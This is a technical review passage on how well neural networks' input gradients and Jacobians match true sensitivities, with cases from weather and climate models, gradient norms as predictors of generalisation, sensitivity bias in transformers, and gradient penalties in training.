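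An adjoint sensitivity is calculated as a vector-Jacobian product, as in backpropagation, but with time steps in place of layers. It is therefore the same mathematical object as an input gradient. Forecasters can use it to choose where to make extra observations (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*). They also need adjoints for data assimilation, which adjusts the initial state so that the forecast fits recent observations.

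Writing an adjoint for a conventional model takes a lot of work, but differentiating a neural network takes almost none. In *Building tangent-linear and adjoint models for data assimilation with neural networks*, Hatfield, Chantry and colleagues therefore proposed emulating part of a weather model with a neural network, then differentiating the network to get tangent-linear and adjoint versions of that part. This works only if a network with accurate outputs also has accurate derivatives.

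### A test with three equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this on a system small enough to have exact derivatives. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. A small disturbance usually makes little difference on a lobe, but between the lobes, where x and y are near zero, it can determine which lobe the state goes to next.

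Differentiating the right-hand sides gives:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of x | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rate of change of y | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| Rate of change of z | y | x | −8/3 |

Over a time step of 0.01, raising y by a tiny amount raises x by about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 times that amount. Multiplying the Jacobians of 25 such steps, each evaluated at the state the system has reached, gives the true Jacobian of a forecast 0.25 time units ahead without using the network.

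Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers (128, 64 and 64 units) to make the same forecast in a single step. Its R² on the test data was 0.9999. They compared seven explanation methods with references built from the true Jacobian. Three were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer.

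| Family | Methods | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Plain gradient | True Jacobian |
| Attribution with a built-in baseline | Gradient × input, three versions of LRP | True Jacobian times the input |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | True Jacobian averaged along the path from the baseline, times the distance travelled |

Each family agreed best with its own reference. The plain gradient was closest to the true Jacobian. For the two attribution families, the agreement was:

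| Measure | With the family's own reference | With the other family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries with the right sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between absolute values | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The 0.86–0.99 range leaves out the version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient × input, compared with 0.95 for the other two versions. The plain gradient had almost no correlation with the methods that have a built-in baseline, between −0.08 and 0.02 when the signs of the scores were kept. Someone who checked gradient × input against an adjoint could therefore mistake a difference in what the two calculations measure for evidence that the network had learned the wrong physics.

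Higgs and colleagues attribute the fairly good sign agreement between families to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the sign of every entry in the Jacobian. But the table of derivatives shows that four entries can change sign. The entry 28 − z does so when z passes 28, and the other three do so with x or y. Multiplying a derivative by a negative input also reverses its sign.

### Worst where the forecasts are best

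The network's gradients reproduced the main feature of the system. They were small on the lobes and largest in the region between them, where y mattered most and z least. But the gradients' accuracy varied from place to place, in a pattern that did not match the forecast errors.

Higgs and colleagues measured the error of each explanation at 500 states as one minus its cosine similarity to the reference. They compared this error with the ratio of the system's sensitivity in its most and least sensitive directions, which is high between the lobes and lower on them. For six of the seven methods, the error fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The network's forecast error rose with the ratio, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. The explanations therefore tended to differ most from the reference on the lobes, where the forecasts were best.

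Their explanation is that disturbances grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. Suppose an input varies by 0.1 and the true derivative is 0.02. A network with a derivative of −0.02 makes an error of only 0.004. If the true derivative is 5, getting the sign wrong produces an error of 1. Training on forecast errors therefore hardly penalises the first mistake compared with the second.

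The choice of measure probably contributes too, because cosine similarity depends on relative errors. If the true derivatives are (10, 0) and the network's are (10, 1), the cosine similarity is 0.995. If they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is 0.71, although the absolute error is the same. In the Lorenz system, the diagonal entries of the table always add up to −13.67, so every small volume of states shrinks by the same factor, about 0.03, over the forecast. A strong response in one direction therefore requires weak responses in others, so a high ratio usually goes with large derivatives. The network's absolute errors may be about the same everywhere but lower the cosine similarity more on the lobes. They would still mislead anyone reading a rescaled saliency map there.

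An accurate model can have the wrong gradient because the derivatives are small, because its output contains a ripple too small to notice, or because some inputs always vary together. As an example of the last case, suppose the true relationship is y = 2x₁, but x₂ equals x₁ in every training example. The models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ all predict perfectly, with gradients (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3). Weather data contain many inputs that nearly duplicate each other, since neighbouring places have similar temperatures and physical balances link the variables. We cannot tell from forecasts of realistic states which model the network has learned, although its gradient depends on it.

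### Four networks and a matched adjoint

The Lorenz study used one network and three variables. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared four networks on simulated convection in a fluid between a hot lower plate and a cold upper one. The simulation had 128 by 64 grid points, and its adjoint came from the same equations and grid as the training data. A mismatch between a network's gradients and the adjoint therefore can't be due to differences in resolution or physics, as it can when researchers compare two separate weather models.

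Chen and colleagues use "sensitivity fidelity" for how well a model's responses to changes in its input agree with a trusted reference, or with established physical knowledge if there is no reference. They propose reporting it alongside forecast error. If g is the adjoint's gradient and ĝ is the network's, their two measures are

relative error = ‖ĝ − g‖ / ‖g‖

cosine similarity = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖).

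They calculate both separately for temperature and velocity, then average the results. The output in their main test was the mean temperature of a small target region 20 forecast steps ahead. The approximate averages over 20 test simulations were:

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of the gradient | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
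| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But three of the four had gradients with a relative error above 1, which is worse than a gradient of zero everywhere. Part of this error came from the gradients having the wrong magnitude. Multiplying a gradient by the best possible constant reduces its relative error to √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity. For the Swin Transformer, the relative error would still be roughly 0.95, barely better than that of a zero gradient.

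In the adjoint's sensitivity map, a continuous band runs back to the plume that later flows into the target region. IFactFormer-RB reproduced this band, but the Swin Transformer broke it into patches of mixed sign and exaggerated the values near the target.

The network with the most accurate forecasts also had the most accurate gradients, so the two may well be related, though four networks are too few to establish how closely. Between the Swin Transformer and AFNO, however, the one with the lower forecast error had the less accurate gradients. Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks' architectures explain the differences, but they haven't tested this by changing one component at a time.

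The differences also affected forecasts from uncertain starting points. When Chen and colleagues disturbed the initial state in the simulation and in each network, IFactFormer-RB reproduced the simulation's response best and the Swin Transformer worst. A single accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that a network will correctly predict how errors in the starting state spread.

### Full-scale weather models

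*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most encouraging comparison for a real storm, Xynthia, a cyclone that struck western Europe in 2010. The paper traces forecast kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay back to the initial fields in both COAMPS, a physical model with an adjoint, and a neural network called a spherical Fourier neural operator.

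Both gradients showed the same narrow filament of moisture as the main influence on the storm's growth. The patterns for water vapour, temperature and north–south wind were also very similar, although the network's were smoother. A network that relied on coincidental correlations could easily have had large derivatives far from the storm. The agreement is therefore good evidence that this network had learned a real physical connection, but only for one storm and one forecast quantity.

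The results for two other models were much less favourable. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist examined the tangent-linear and adjoint versions of GraphCast and NeuralGCM in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (2024). GraphCast is a graph neural network, while NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with learned components. In a 2026 paper, they compared both models with MPAS-A, a conventional weather model.

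Higgs and colleagues report that the networks' derivatives were numerically exact in that comparison but physically implausible. Wind carries air from place to place, so a forecast for one location should depend on conditions upwind. GraphCast's gradients lacked this upwind structure, and some of the sensitivity wrongly stayed at the original location. GraphCast also overestimated the sensitivity to moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM's gradients were noisy from one vertical level to the next. A data assimilation system that relied on such gradients could correct the wrong part of the initial state.

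MPAS-A and COAMPS are also models, with their own errors. Some of the disagreement could come from differences in resolution or in how the models represent clouds and moisture. Those differences would not easily explain a sensitivity that stays in place while the air moves. The favourable and unfavourable findings can both be right, since they concern different networks, forecast quantities and weather situations.

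In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) checked whether GraphDOP's gradients made meteorological sense, since they had no matching adjoint to compare them with. GraphDOP, developed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns directly from satellite and ground observations instead of from a reconstruction of the whole atmosphere.

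One comparison used the derivatives of a 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, with respect to satellite measurements. Early in training, the derivatives were small. By the end, the largest lay to the west of the island, as they should in a region of strong westerly winds. Another comparison used a forecast of surface pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022. For the one-day forecast, the important humidity measurements lay just west of Ireland, where the storm was. For the two- and three-day forecasts, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems present at the time.

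Laloyaux and colleagues also estimated how much each observation changed the forecast error. They computed the error's gradients at two inputs, the new observations and the values an earlier forecast had predicted for them. They then added the gradients and multiplied the sum by the difference between the inputs. Because the error is a squared quantity, this is a two-point version of integrated gradients. Most types of observation reduced the error, but two microwave channels increased it, possibly because they mix signals from the ground and the air.

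Around Antarctica, the importance of the observations changed with the length of the forecast. Temperature readings from weather balloons accounted for about 3% of the change in error in one-day forecasts but only 0.5% in four-day forecasts, while the share of one infrared satellite channel rose from 2% to 3%. This is plausible, since a longer forecast depends on weather further away, where there are few balloons.

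These results rule out some gross failures, such as a forecast for Ireland that depends mainly on weather to the east. However, plausible maps are weaker evidence than a close match with an adjoint. In the convection study, the Swin Transformer's gradients also shifted towards the right area, but only the comparison with the adjoint showed how inaccurate they were. Laloyaux and colleagues describe part of their interpretation of the Irish storm as speculation.

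### Right about the model or right about the world

Researchers who don't have an adjoint can still run a finite-difference check. They change the input slightly, run the model again and compare the change in the output with the change the gradient predicts. This tests whether the gradient correctly describes the model's sensitivity, which may still differ from the sensitivity of the real system. For example, the gradients of the four convection networks closely predicted how the networks responded to disturbances, even when those responses were wrong for the fluid.

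The check is especially useful for generative models, whose gradients are harder to compute. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cBottle, which turns random noise into a realistic state of the atmosphere for a given date, time and map of sea surface temperatures. cBottle does this in many small steps, and ordinary backpropagation through all of them isn't feasible, so the researchers solved an adjoint equation that carries the gradient back through the steps.

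One test used the sunlight reflected to space from a patch of the North Atlantic. With the random noise fixed, it compared the output's actual changes over two months with the gradient multiplied by the change in input, including the changes in date and time. The typical error was 0.76 watts per square metre. For the net radiation of the whole planet between 1971 and 2020, the error was 0.465 watts per square metre, or 0.07 for yearly averages. An earlier study with physical models had an error of 0.23 on the yearly measure.

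By this check, the gradients look very good. But in the Pacific, the sensitivity of the planet's radiation to sea surface temperature was 10 to 100 times larger than in the physical models. Dobra and colleagues suspect that cBottle relies heavily on the date, and that derivatives with respect to temperature alone therefore describe its behavior incompletely.

The Pacific values can be wrong even though the check went well, because each comparison tests the gradient only in the direction the inputs changed. If two neighbouring areas have derivatives of 100 and −99 and both warm by one degree, the predicted change is 1, the same as for derivatives of 0.5 and 0.5. Warming each area separately in the model would show whether the large derivatives describe cBottle, but even if they do, they might not match how the real climate responds.

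Chen and colleagues tried to address both questions for CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño from 12 months of ocean and atmosphere data. They averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events. The resulting patterns held when they left out individual events, including the three strongest, and the gradients correctly predicted the network's response to larger input changes. The patterns also matched known precursors of El Niño, such as a warm eastern Pacific and a cool tropical North Atlantic from about nine months ahead.

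Only the match with known precursors is evidence about the real world, and the researchers rightly call it consistency rather than direct validation. It can't confirm previously unknown precursors, which are what someone using the network for discovery would most want to find.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested gradients more directly in an experiment with two weather models. They used GraphCast's gradients to improve its starting conditions. They ran a forecast, measured its error against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly in the direction that reduced the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 forecasts in 2020. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case, so the gradients clearly captured how GraphCast's forecasts respond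 to changes in the starting conditions.

Vonich and Hakim gave the same changed starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another neural network. If the changes had mainly corrected mistakes in the initial weather data, they should have helped Pangu-Weather almost as much as GraphCast. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, so much of GraphCast's improvement evidently came from changes that compensated for its own faults. The researchers' earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar improvements in both models, so that case had overstated how much the changes help other models.

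In the follow-up *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted both the initial state and GraphCast's weights, but accepted a change to the initial state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average error reductions shrank from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections to the weather data, but they could still reproduce errors in ERA5, because the researchers judged both models against it.

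## Using the gradient norm to compare models and flag inputs

Most models have no adjoint to check their gradients against, but we can still measure how large the gradients are and test whether models with smaller ones make fewer mistakes. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. At each input, the norm measures the model's average response to random noise. Norms of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4 at four test images give the model a score of 0.2. The calculation needs no labels, so a hospital choosing between two classifiers could run it on last month's scans before the diagnoses came in.

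A low Jacobian norm is not by itself a sign of quality, because a model that gives every input the same probabilities has a norm of zero and is useless. Comparing norms makes sense only among models that already fit their training data.

### Thousands of networks on small images

Novak and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea in 2018, on fully connected image classifiers. They wanted to know why networks with huge numbers of parameters often do better on new data than smaller ones, when simpler models should generalise better. They suspected that parameter count was the wrong measure of simplicity, because what matters is how a function behaves where the data lie. For example, x³ sin x looks more complicated than x, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is almost exactly zero.

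One experiment measured the Jacobian norm along ellipses through the space of images, averaging over 128 training runs of a 20-layer network that classified handwritten digits. The norm stayed roughly constant on random ellipses, which never came near a real digit. On ellipses through three training images, it dropped sharply near each image. Between two training images, the norm was higher if the images showed different digits than if they showed the same one, probably because a blend of two 3s looks more like a digit than a blend of a 3 and an 8. Sensitivity measured on random inputs is therefore a poor estimate of a network's sensitivity on the images it will receive in use.

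For the main comparison, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with random combinations of settings, including widths from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers. They kept only those that classified every training image correctly, which left 2,160 on CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap is the accuracy on training data minus the accuracy on test data, so for these networks it equals the test error. Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap, and the same was true on three other image datasets. The network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Training loss did not predict the gap well.

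They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting:

| Setting | Smaller gap and lower norm | Larger gap and higher norm |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | True | Random |
| Data augmentation (shifted and mirrored images) | With | Without |
| Activation function | ReLU | HardSigmoid, which levels off at 0 and 1 |
| Batches | Small | The whole training set at once |

The ReLU result is the least obvious, since one might expect a function that levels off to respond less. The full-batch networks also used a different optimiser, L-BFGS, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

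### Why a small norm doesn't mean a safe prediction

If sensitive networks make more errors, a network might also misclassify the inputs with the largest gradient norms. Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the very largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

The softmax factor explains both findings. With two classes, the rows of the probability Jacobian are ∇p and −∇p, where ∇p = p(1 − p)∇m and m is the margin between the logits. The Frobenius norm is therefore

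‖J‖ = √2 p(1 − p)‖∇m‖.

If ‖∇m‖ is 2 at every input, the norms are:

| Probability of the correct class | Log-loss | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.0003 |

The norm is largest when the model is undecided and equally small for confident correct predictions and confident errors. In terms of the log-loss l, the factor is e⁻ˡ(1 − e⁻ˡ), which rises until l = 0.69 and then falls. Novak and colleagues derive approximately the same curve for the correct class's probability when there are many classes, assuming the logit gradients are about equally large for all classes and inputs.

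With many classes, a confident error also shrinks the whole Jacobian, because when one class has nearly all the probability, small changes in the logits barely change the probability of any class.

In the two-class table, ranking inputs by norm gives the same order as ranking them by the model's uncertainty, which needs no backward pass. The norm adds information only to the extent that ‖∇m‖ varies between inputs. It may not find more errors than the model's top probability does, so the two are worth comparing before using the norm to flag errors. A large norm is a good reason to have a person review an input, but inputs with small norms may also need review.

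The same factor affects the average for a whole model. Suppose two networks both have ‖∇m‖ = 2 everywhere. One is undecided on 5% of the test images and the other on 20%, and both are 99.99% confident about the rest. Their average norms are 0.036 and 0.142, although their margins are equally steep. Some of the correlation that Novak and colleagues found may therefore reflect how often the networks were unsure. This explanation fits their finding that the logit Jacobian, which has no softmax factor, predicted test performance less well.

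### Loss or accuracy

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about logits. They added noise to test images and measured the variance of the resulting change in the output, which they call S and which needs only forward passes. Across many convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the logarithms of S and of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. They then compared S with the Jacobian norm on four stronger architectures, with test accuracies of up to 87%. The correlations with the test loss were:

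| Measure | Computed from probabilities | Computed from logits |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| S | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Forouzesh and colleagues blame the weak results for probabilities on confident errors, where the softmax factor hides the sensitivity. But they also predicted the log-loss, which depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong, while Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy.

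Doubling every logit, for example, doubles the logit Jacobian and increases the log-loss on confident errors, so the norm and the loss can rise together without any change in accuracy. The probability Jacobian can shrink at the same time. At a margin of 5 with ‖∇m‖ = 2, the derivative of the probability is 0.0133. After doubling, the margin is 10, ‖∇m‖ is 4, and the derivative is 0.00018, about 73 times smaller.

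An experiment in the 2020 paper's appendix suggests that this happens in practice. For networks trained on handwritten digits, S had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but −0.76 with the error rate, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. Forouzesh and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. Afterwards, S still had a correlation of 0.84 with the loss, but only 0.09 with the error rate. Using S to choose the most accurate of these networks would therefore have worked badly before calibration and about as well as chance after it.

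Another problem is that S averages the changes in all the logits before taking the variance, so it measures the sensitivity of the average logit, which doesn't affect the softmax output. S can work only if the average logit's response happens to be proportional to the responses that affect predictions. For probabilities, the published formula would give exactly zero for every model, because probabilities always add up to 1. The 0.38 in the table must come from a different calculation or from rounding error. The two results for the Jacobian norm don't have this problem and are the better evidence.

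The study still extends the link between sensitivity and test loss beyond fully connected networks. Batch normalisation, dropout and max-pooling, three standard ways to improve generalisation, all reduced both S and the loss, and the link also appeared in a model that predicted house prices. Forouzesh and colleagues explain the link through the part of the loss that comes from differences between retrained copies of a model. If a network's weights behaved like independent random numbers, this part would be proportional to S. The explanation leaves out errors that all copies share. They also point out that S is calculated without the data's labels, so it can't be used to find wrong ones.

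### What the theory supports

In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) give a theoretical reason to expect less sensitive networks to generalise. Their argument starts from the distance between a training input and the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

Suppose the correct logit exceeds every other by at least 3, and the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian is at most 2 throughout the surrounding region. A step of length r then changes the vector of logits by at most 2r, and the difference between any two logits by at most √2 × 2r. The prediction can't change until this reaches 3, so the distance is at least 3/(2√2) ≈ 1.06. In general,

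distance ≥ m/(√2 L),

where m is the smallest difference between the correct logit and a rival and L is the largest spectral norm nearby.

If this distance is at least γ for every training input, a new input very close to a training input gets the same class. The remaining question is how many small regions of this kind it takes to cover all realistic inputs. For data that lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the number grows like (C/γ)ᵏ, where C describes the size and shape of the surface. With N classes and n training examples, the generalisation gap is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

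√(log 2 × N × 2ᵏ⁺¹ × (C/γ)ᵏ / n) + √(2 log(1/δ) / n).

The formula includes neither the depth nor the width of the network, an improvement on earlier bounds that grew with one or the other. But its values are usually far too large to be useful. For 10 classes, 50,000 training images, a surface of only 10 dimensions and a distance as large as C/2, the first term is 17, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

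The formula therefore supports the direction of the relationship, but not a prediction for any particular network. It also concerns a slightly different quantity from the one in the experiments. Sokolić and colleagues need a limit on the worst-case sensitivity throughout a region around each training input, and an average over test inputs is weak evidence about the worst region. Also, L appears only in the ratio m/L. Doubling the logits doubles both m and L, so the distance doesn't change. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) likewise combines Jacobian norms with the output margin, and also includes the sizes of the hidden layers' activations. This later bound avoids exponential growth with depth when its terms are moderate.

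### Transformers and low sensitivity

For a function that takes bits as input, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped on their own. Parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd, has a sensitivity of 10 at every 10-bit input. A function that reports whether there are any 1s has an average sensitivity of 0.02, because most inputs have at least two 1s and flipping one bit can't remove them all.

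*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. With random weights, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity, and the difference persisted after training on random labels. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when a transformer fits a highly sensitive function on long inputs, small changes to its weights ruin the fit.

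The theory doesn't always predict what a transformer can learn at practical input lengths. In the experiments in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026), transformers learned FIRST, a function that returns the first bit of its input, at such lengths. The paper's theory suggests they shouldn't be able to, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer, while almost every randomly initialised transformer has some long inputs at which no single bit flip changes its output.

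Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the comparison to images and text. They added noise to one image patch or text token at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10 training images, it changed 37% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 8% for ResNet-18, both convolutional networks, and less than 1% for two vision transformers, although all had similar training accuracies. ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also divides images into patches, changed its prediction 8% of the time, so the use of patches doesn't explain the transformers' lower rate. For large models pretrained on ImageNet, the rates were much closer, at 1.9% for a transformer and 3.4% for a convolutional network.

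These rates depend on a model's margin as well as its gradient norm. A network with a margin of 10 and a slope of 2 keeps its prediction until the input has moved by 5, while one with a margin of 1 and a slope of 1 changes its prediction after the input has moved by 1. The steeper network has the more stable predictions, so a low rate of changed predictions can just mean that the model is confident. The rates also depend on how researchers add noise. The gap between the architectures narrowed when Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to the whole image. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that measuring the effect of one token at a time has serious drawbacks and proposes measuring noise stability instead.

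### Cause, correlation and useful sensitivity

The paired comparisons by Novak and colleagues show that sensitivity and the generalisation gap are correlated, but not that one causes the other, since switching to random labels, for example, affects both directly. To test for causation more directly, researchers have to change the sensitivity itself, as Vasudeva and colleagues did by training a vision transformer to give similar outputs with and without noise in one patch. Its accuracy on corrupted test images rose, most clearly for noise and blur. This is better evidence than a correlation, but training with noise would be expected to help with noise, and this kind of penalty may also change other properties of the model.

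Some tasks require a sensitive model. A network that computes parity has to respond to every bit, and a weather model has to respond strongly to small disturbances where the atmosphere does. Novak and colleagues warn against applying their results to weather forecasting. Natural photographs are a favourable case because small changes to the pixels rarely change what a photograph shows.

A preference for insensitive functions can hurt a model's performance. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes training data with noisy features, constructed so that the best predictor from those features is less sensitive than the true function. Transformers tended to learn that predictor and did worse on clean data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that neural networks' preference for simple functions works well on average but can hurt performance on some tasks. The preference also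 depends on design choices such as the activation function.

The kind of input change a model is sensitive to matters as well as how sensitive it is. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Changing one of the numbers always changes the correct answer, but slight noise in a number's embedding shouldn't. The network fitted its training examples by about epoch 500, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Its sensitivity to noise began to fall around epoch 3,000. This fall was a sign of progress that neither accuracy nor training loss revealed, but a network that had also become insensitive to replacing one number with another couldn't have added correctly.

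### Two Jacobians with the same norm

Two encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use, can have the same Jacobian norm but respond differently to their inputs. Suppose each has two inputs and two outputs. The first has a Jacobian with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the second has one with rows (7, 0) and (0, 1). Both Jacobians have a Frobenius norm of √50 ≈ 7.07. The first encoder responds equally to both inputs, but the second responds seven times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂. If x₁ is an object's shape and x₂ its position, the second encoder may distinguish a circle from a square but record the object's position poorly.

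The singular values of a Jacobian, which give the strength of its response along its separate directions, are (5, 5) for the first encoder and (7, 1) for the second. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, summarise them with the Jacobian effective rank:

JER = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ².

The JER is 10²/50 = 2 for the first encoder and 8²/50 = 1.28 for the second. A Jacobian with k equal singular values has a JER of k, and one that responds along a single direction has a JER of 1. Doubling every output leaves the JER unchanged, so it measures how evenly the sensitivity is spread but not its size.

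Chung and Kim applied this to 26 pretrained vision encoders. A full Jacobian would be too large to compute, so they estimated the leading singular values from 32 random directions, which makes 32 the highest possible score. They compared these scores with the encoders' accuracy on a task that requires recording which shape is where. The encoder saw a picture of two coloured shapes and had to pick out the picture with the same arrangement in different colours. The other options had the same shapes in different arrangements. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

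| Encoder | JER on photographs | JER on random noise | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (ResNet-50) | 28.8 | 29.4 | 44.6% |
| SwAV (ResNet-50) | 29.9 | 28.5 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 24.2 | 14.5 | 30.2% |
| MoCo v3 (ViT-B/16) | 16.3 | 24.4 | 22.4% |
| MAE (ViT-B/16) | 27.9 | 19.1 | 18.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.8 | 18.3 | 13.8% |

Across all 26 encoders, JER on photographs had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, while three measures of how evenly the encoders' output vectors were spread had correlations of 0.11 or less. Chung and Kim suggest that the training objective explains the difference. The Barlow Twins objective, for example, penalizes outputs that duplicate one another, which should keep the encoder's responses to different changes distinct.

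The correlation depends heavily on the three ResNet-50 encoders, which had the three highest JERs and the three highest accuracies. Without them, the published values give a correlation of only about 0.46. Also, 21 of the 26 encoders scored below 25%, so much of the correlation reflects how strongly they favored the wrong pictures. A second test, in which 13 versions of CLIP matched photographs with captions in 7,511 trials, is more convincing. The correlation was again 0.69, and it remained after controlling for architecture and ImageNet accuracy.

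Chung and Kim point out that a high JER is not, in general, a sign of quality. Encoders with random weights averaged 30.9, close to the maximum, and training lowered the value for every encoder. To be useful, an encoder has to ignore some changes in its input. The JER can help show whether it ignores too many, but only for tasks that depend on the kind of detail it might have lost.

### Making the comparison fair

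Many of the differences between published norms have nothing to do with the models' quality. A fair comparison removes them in this order:

1. Use models with about the same training accuracy, and compute the norms at the same test inputs. Several retrained copies of each model show how much of the difference is due to chance.
2. Differentiate with respect to the same input, such as the original pixel values, so that different preprocessing doesn't rescale the gradients.
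3. Use the same output for all the models. It is safest to report norms for both class probabilities and logit differences, since the two can rank the models differently.
4. Calibrate each model with temperature scaling before comparing the norms. This needs some labelled data. Without labels, we can divide the margin between the top two logits by the norm of its gradient. The result is a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, and doubling the logits doesn't change it: 5/2 and 10/4 are both 2.5.
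5. Report the median and the largest values as well as the mean. In the example of a network that was undecided on 5% of its test images, those few images contributed over 99% of the average norm.
6. Report inputs from the data separately from blends, noise or other unrealistic inputs. In the table of encoders, DINOv2 has a higher JER than MoCo v3 on photographs and a lower one on noise, so averaging the two would hide a reversal.

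If labels are available, measuring accuracy directly is usually better. For a model that is 90% accurate, 400 labelled test inputs give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. None of these studies shows that a gradient norm can predict a new model's accuracy that closely. The norm is more useful for choosing which inputs to label first, provided that the selection also includes some inputs with small norms, because the confident errors are among them.

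## Penalising the gradient norm during training

A gradient penalty changes a model's sensitivity directly by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the input gradients. Researchers use these penalties to make models more robust to noise and attacks, to get steadier gradient maps and to stabilise the critics that train image generators. The main difficulty is that a model can often reach a small gradient norm without gaining these benefits.

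### The penalised loss and the training step

For a training input x with label y, the usual form is

ℓ(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓs(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, s is the quantity whose gradient we penalise and λ sets the strength. The quantity s can be a logit, a probability or the loss itself. With several outputs, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian replaces the squared gradient norm.

Each training step starts with a forward pass and a backward pass that continues to the input, which gives ∇ₓs. The program squares the entries, adds them up and adds λ times the sum to the loss. A second backward pass differentiates this total with respect to the weights. It must go through the first backward pass as well as the forward pass, because the input gradient depends on the weights.

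The model s = uvx, with input x and weights u and v, has input gradient uv. The penalty is therefore λu²v², and its derivative with respect to u is 2λuv². For u = 2, v = 3 and λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.36, and its derivatives are 0.36 for u and 0.24 for v. Training software normally keeps no record of the operations in a backward pass, so it treats uv as a constant. The penalty then appears in the reported loss but doesn't affect the weights. In PyTorch, the option `create_graph=True` keeps the record.

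The second differentiation takes time and memory. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that training with a penalty on the loss gradient took about four times as long as ordinary training. Penalising the full Jacobian would take one extra backward pass per output, so most implementations estimate its norm from a random combination of the outputs.

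### From double backpropagation to Jacobian penalties

Drucker and LeCun introduced the method in 1992 as "double backpropagation". To improve generalisation, they penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

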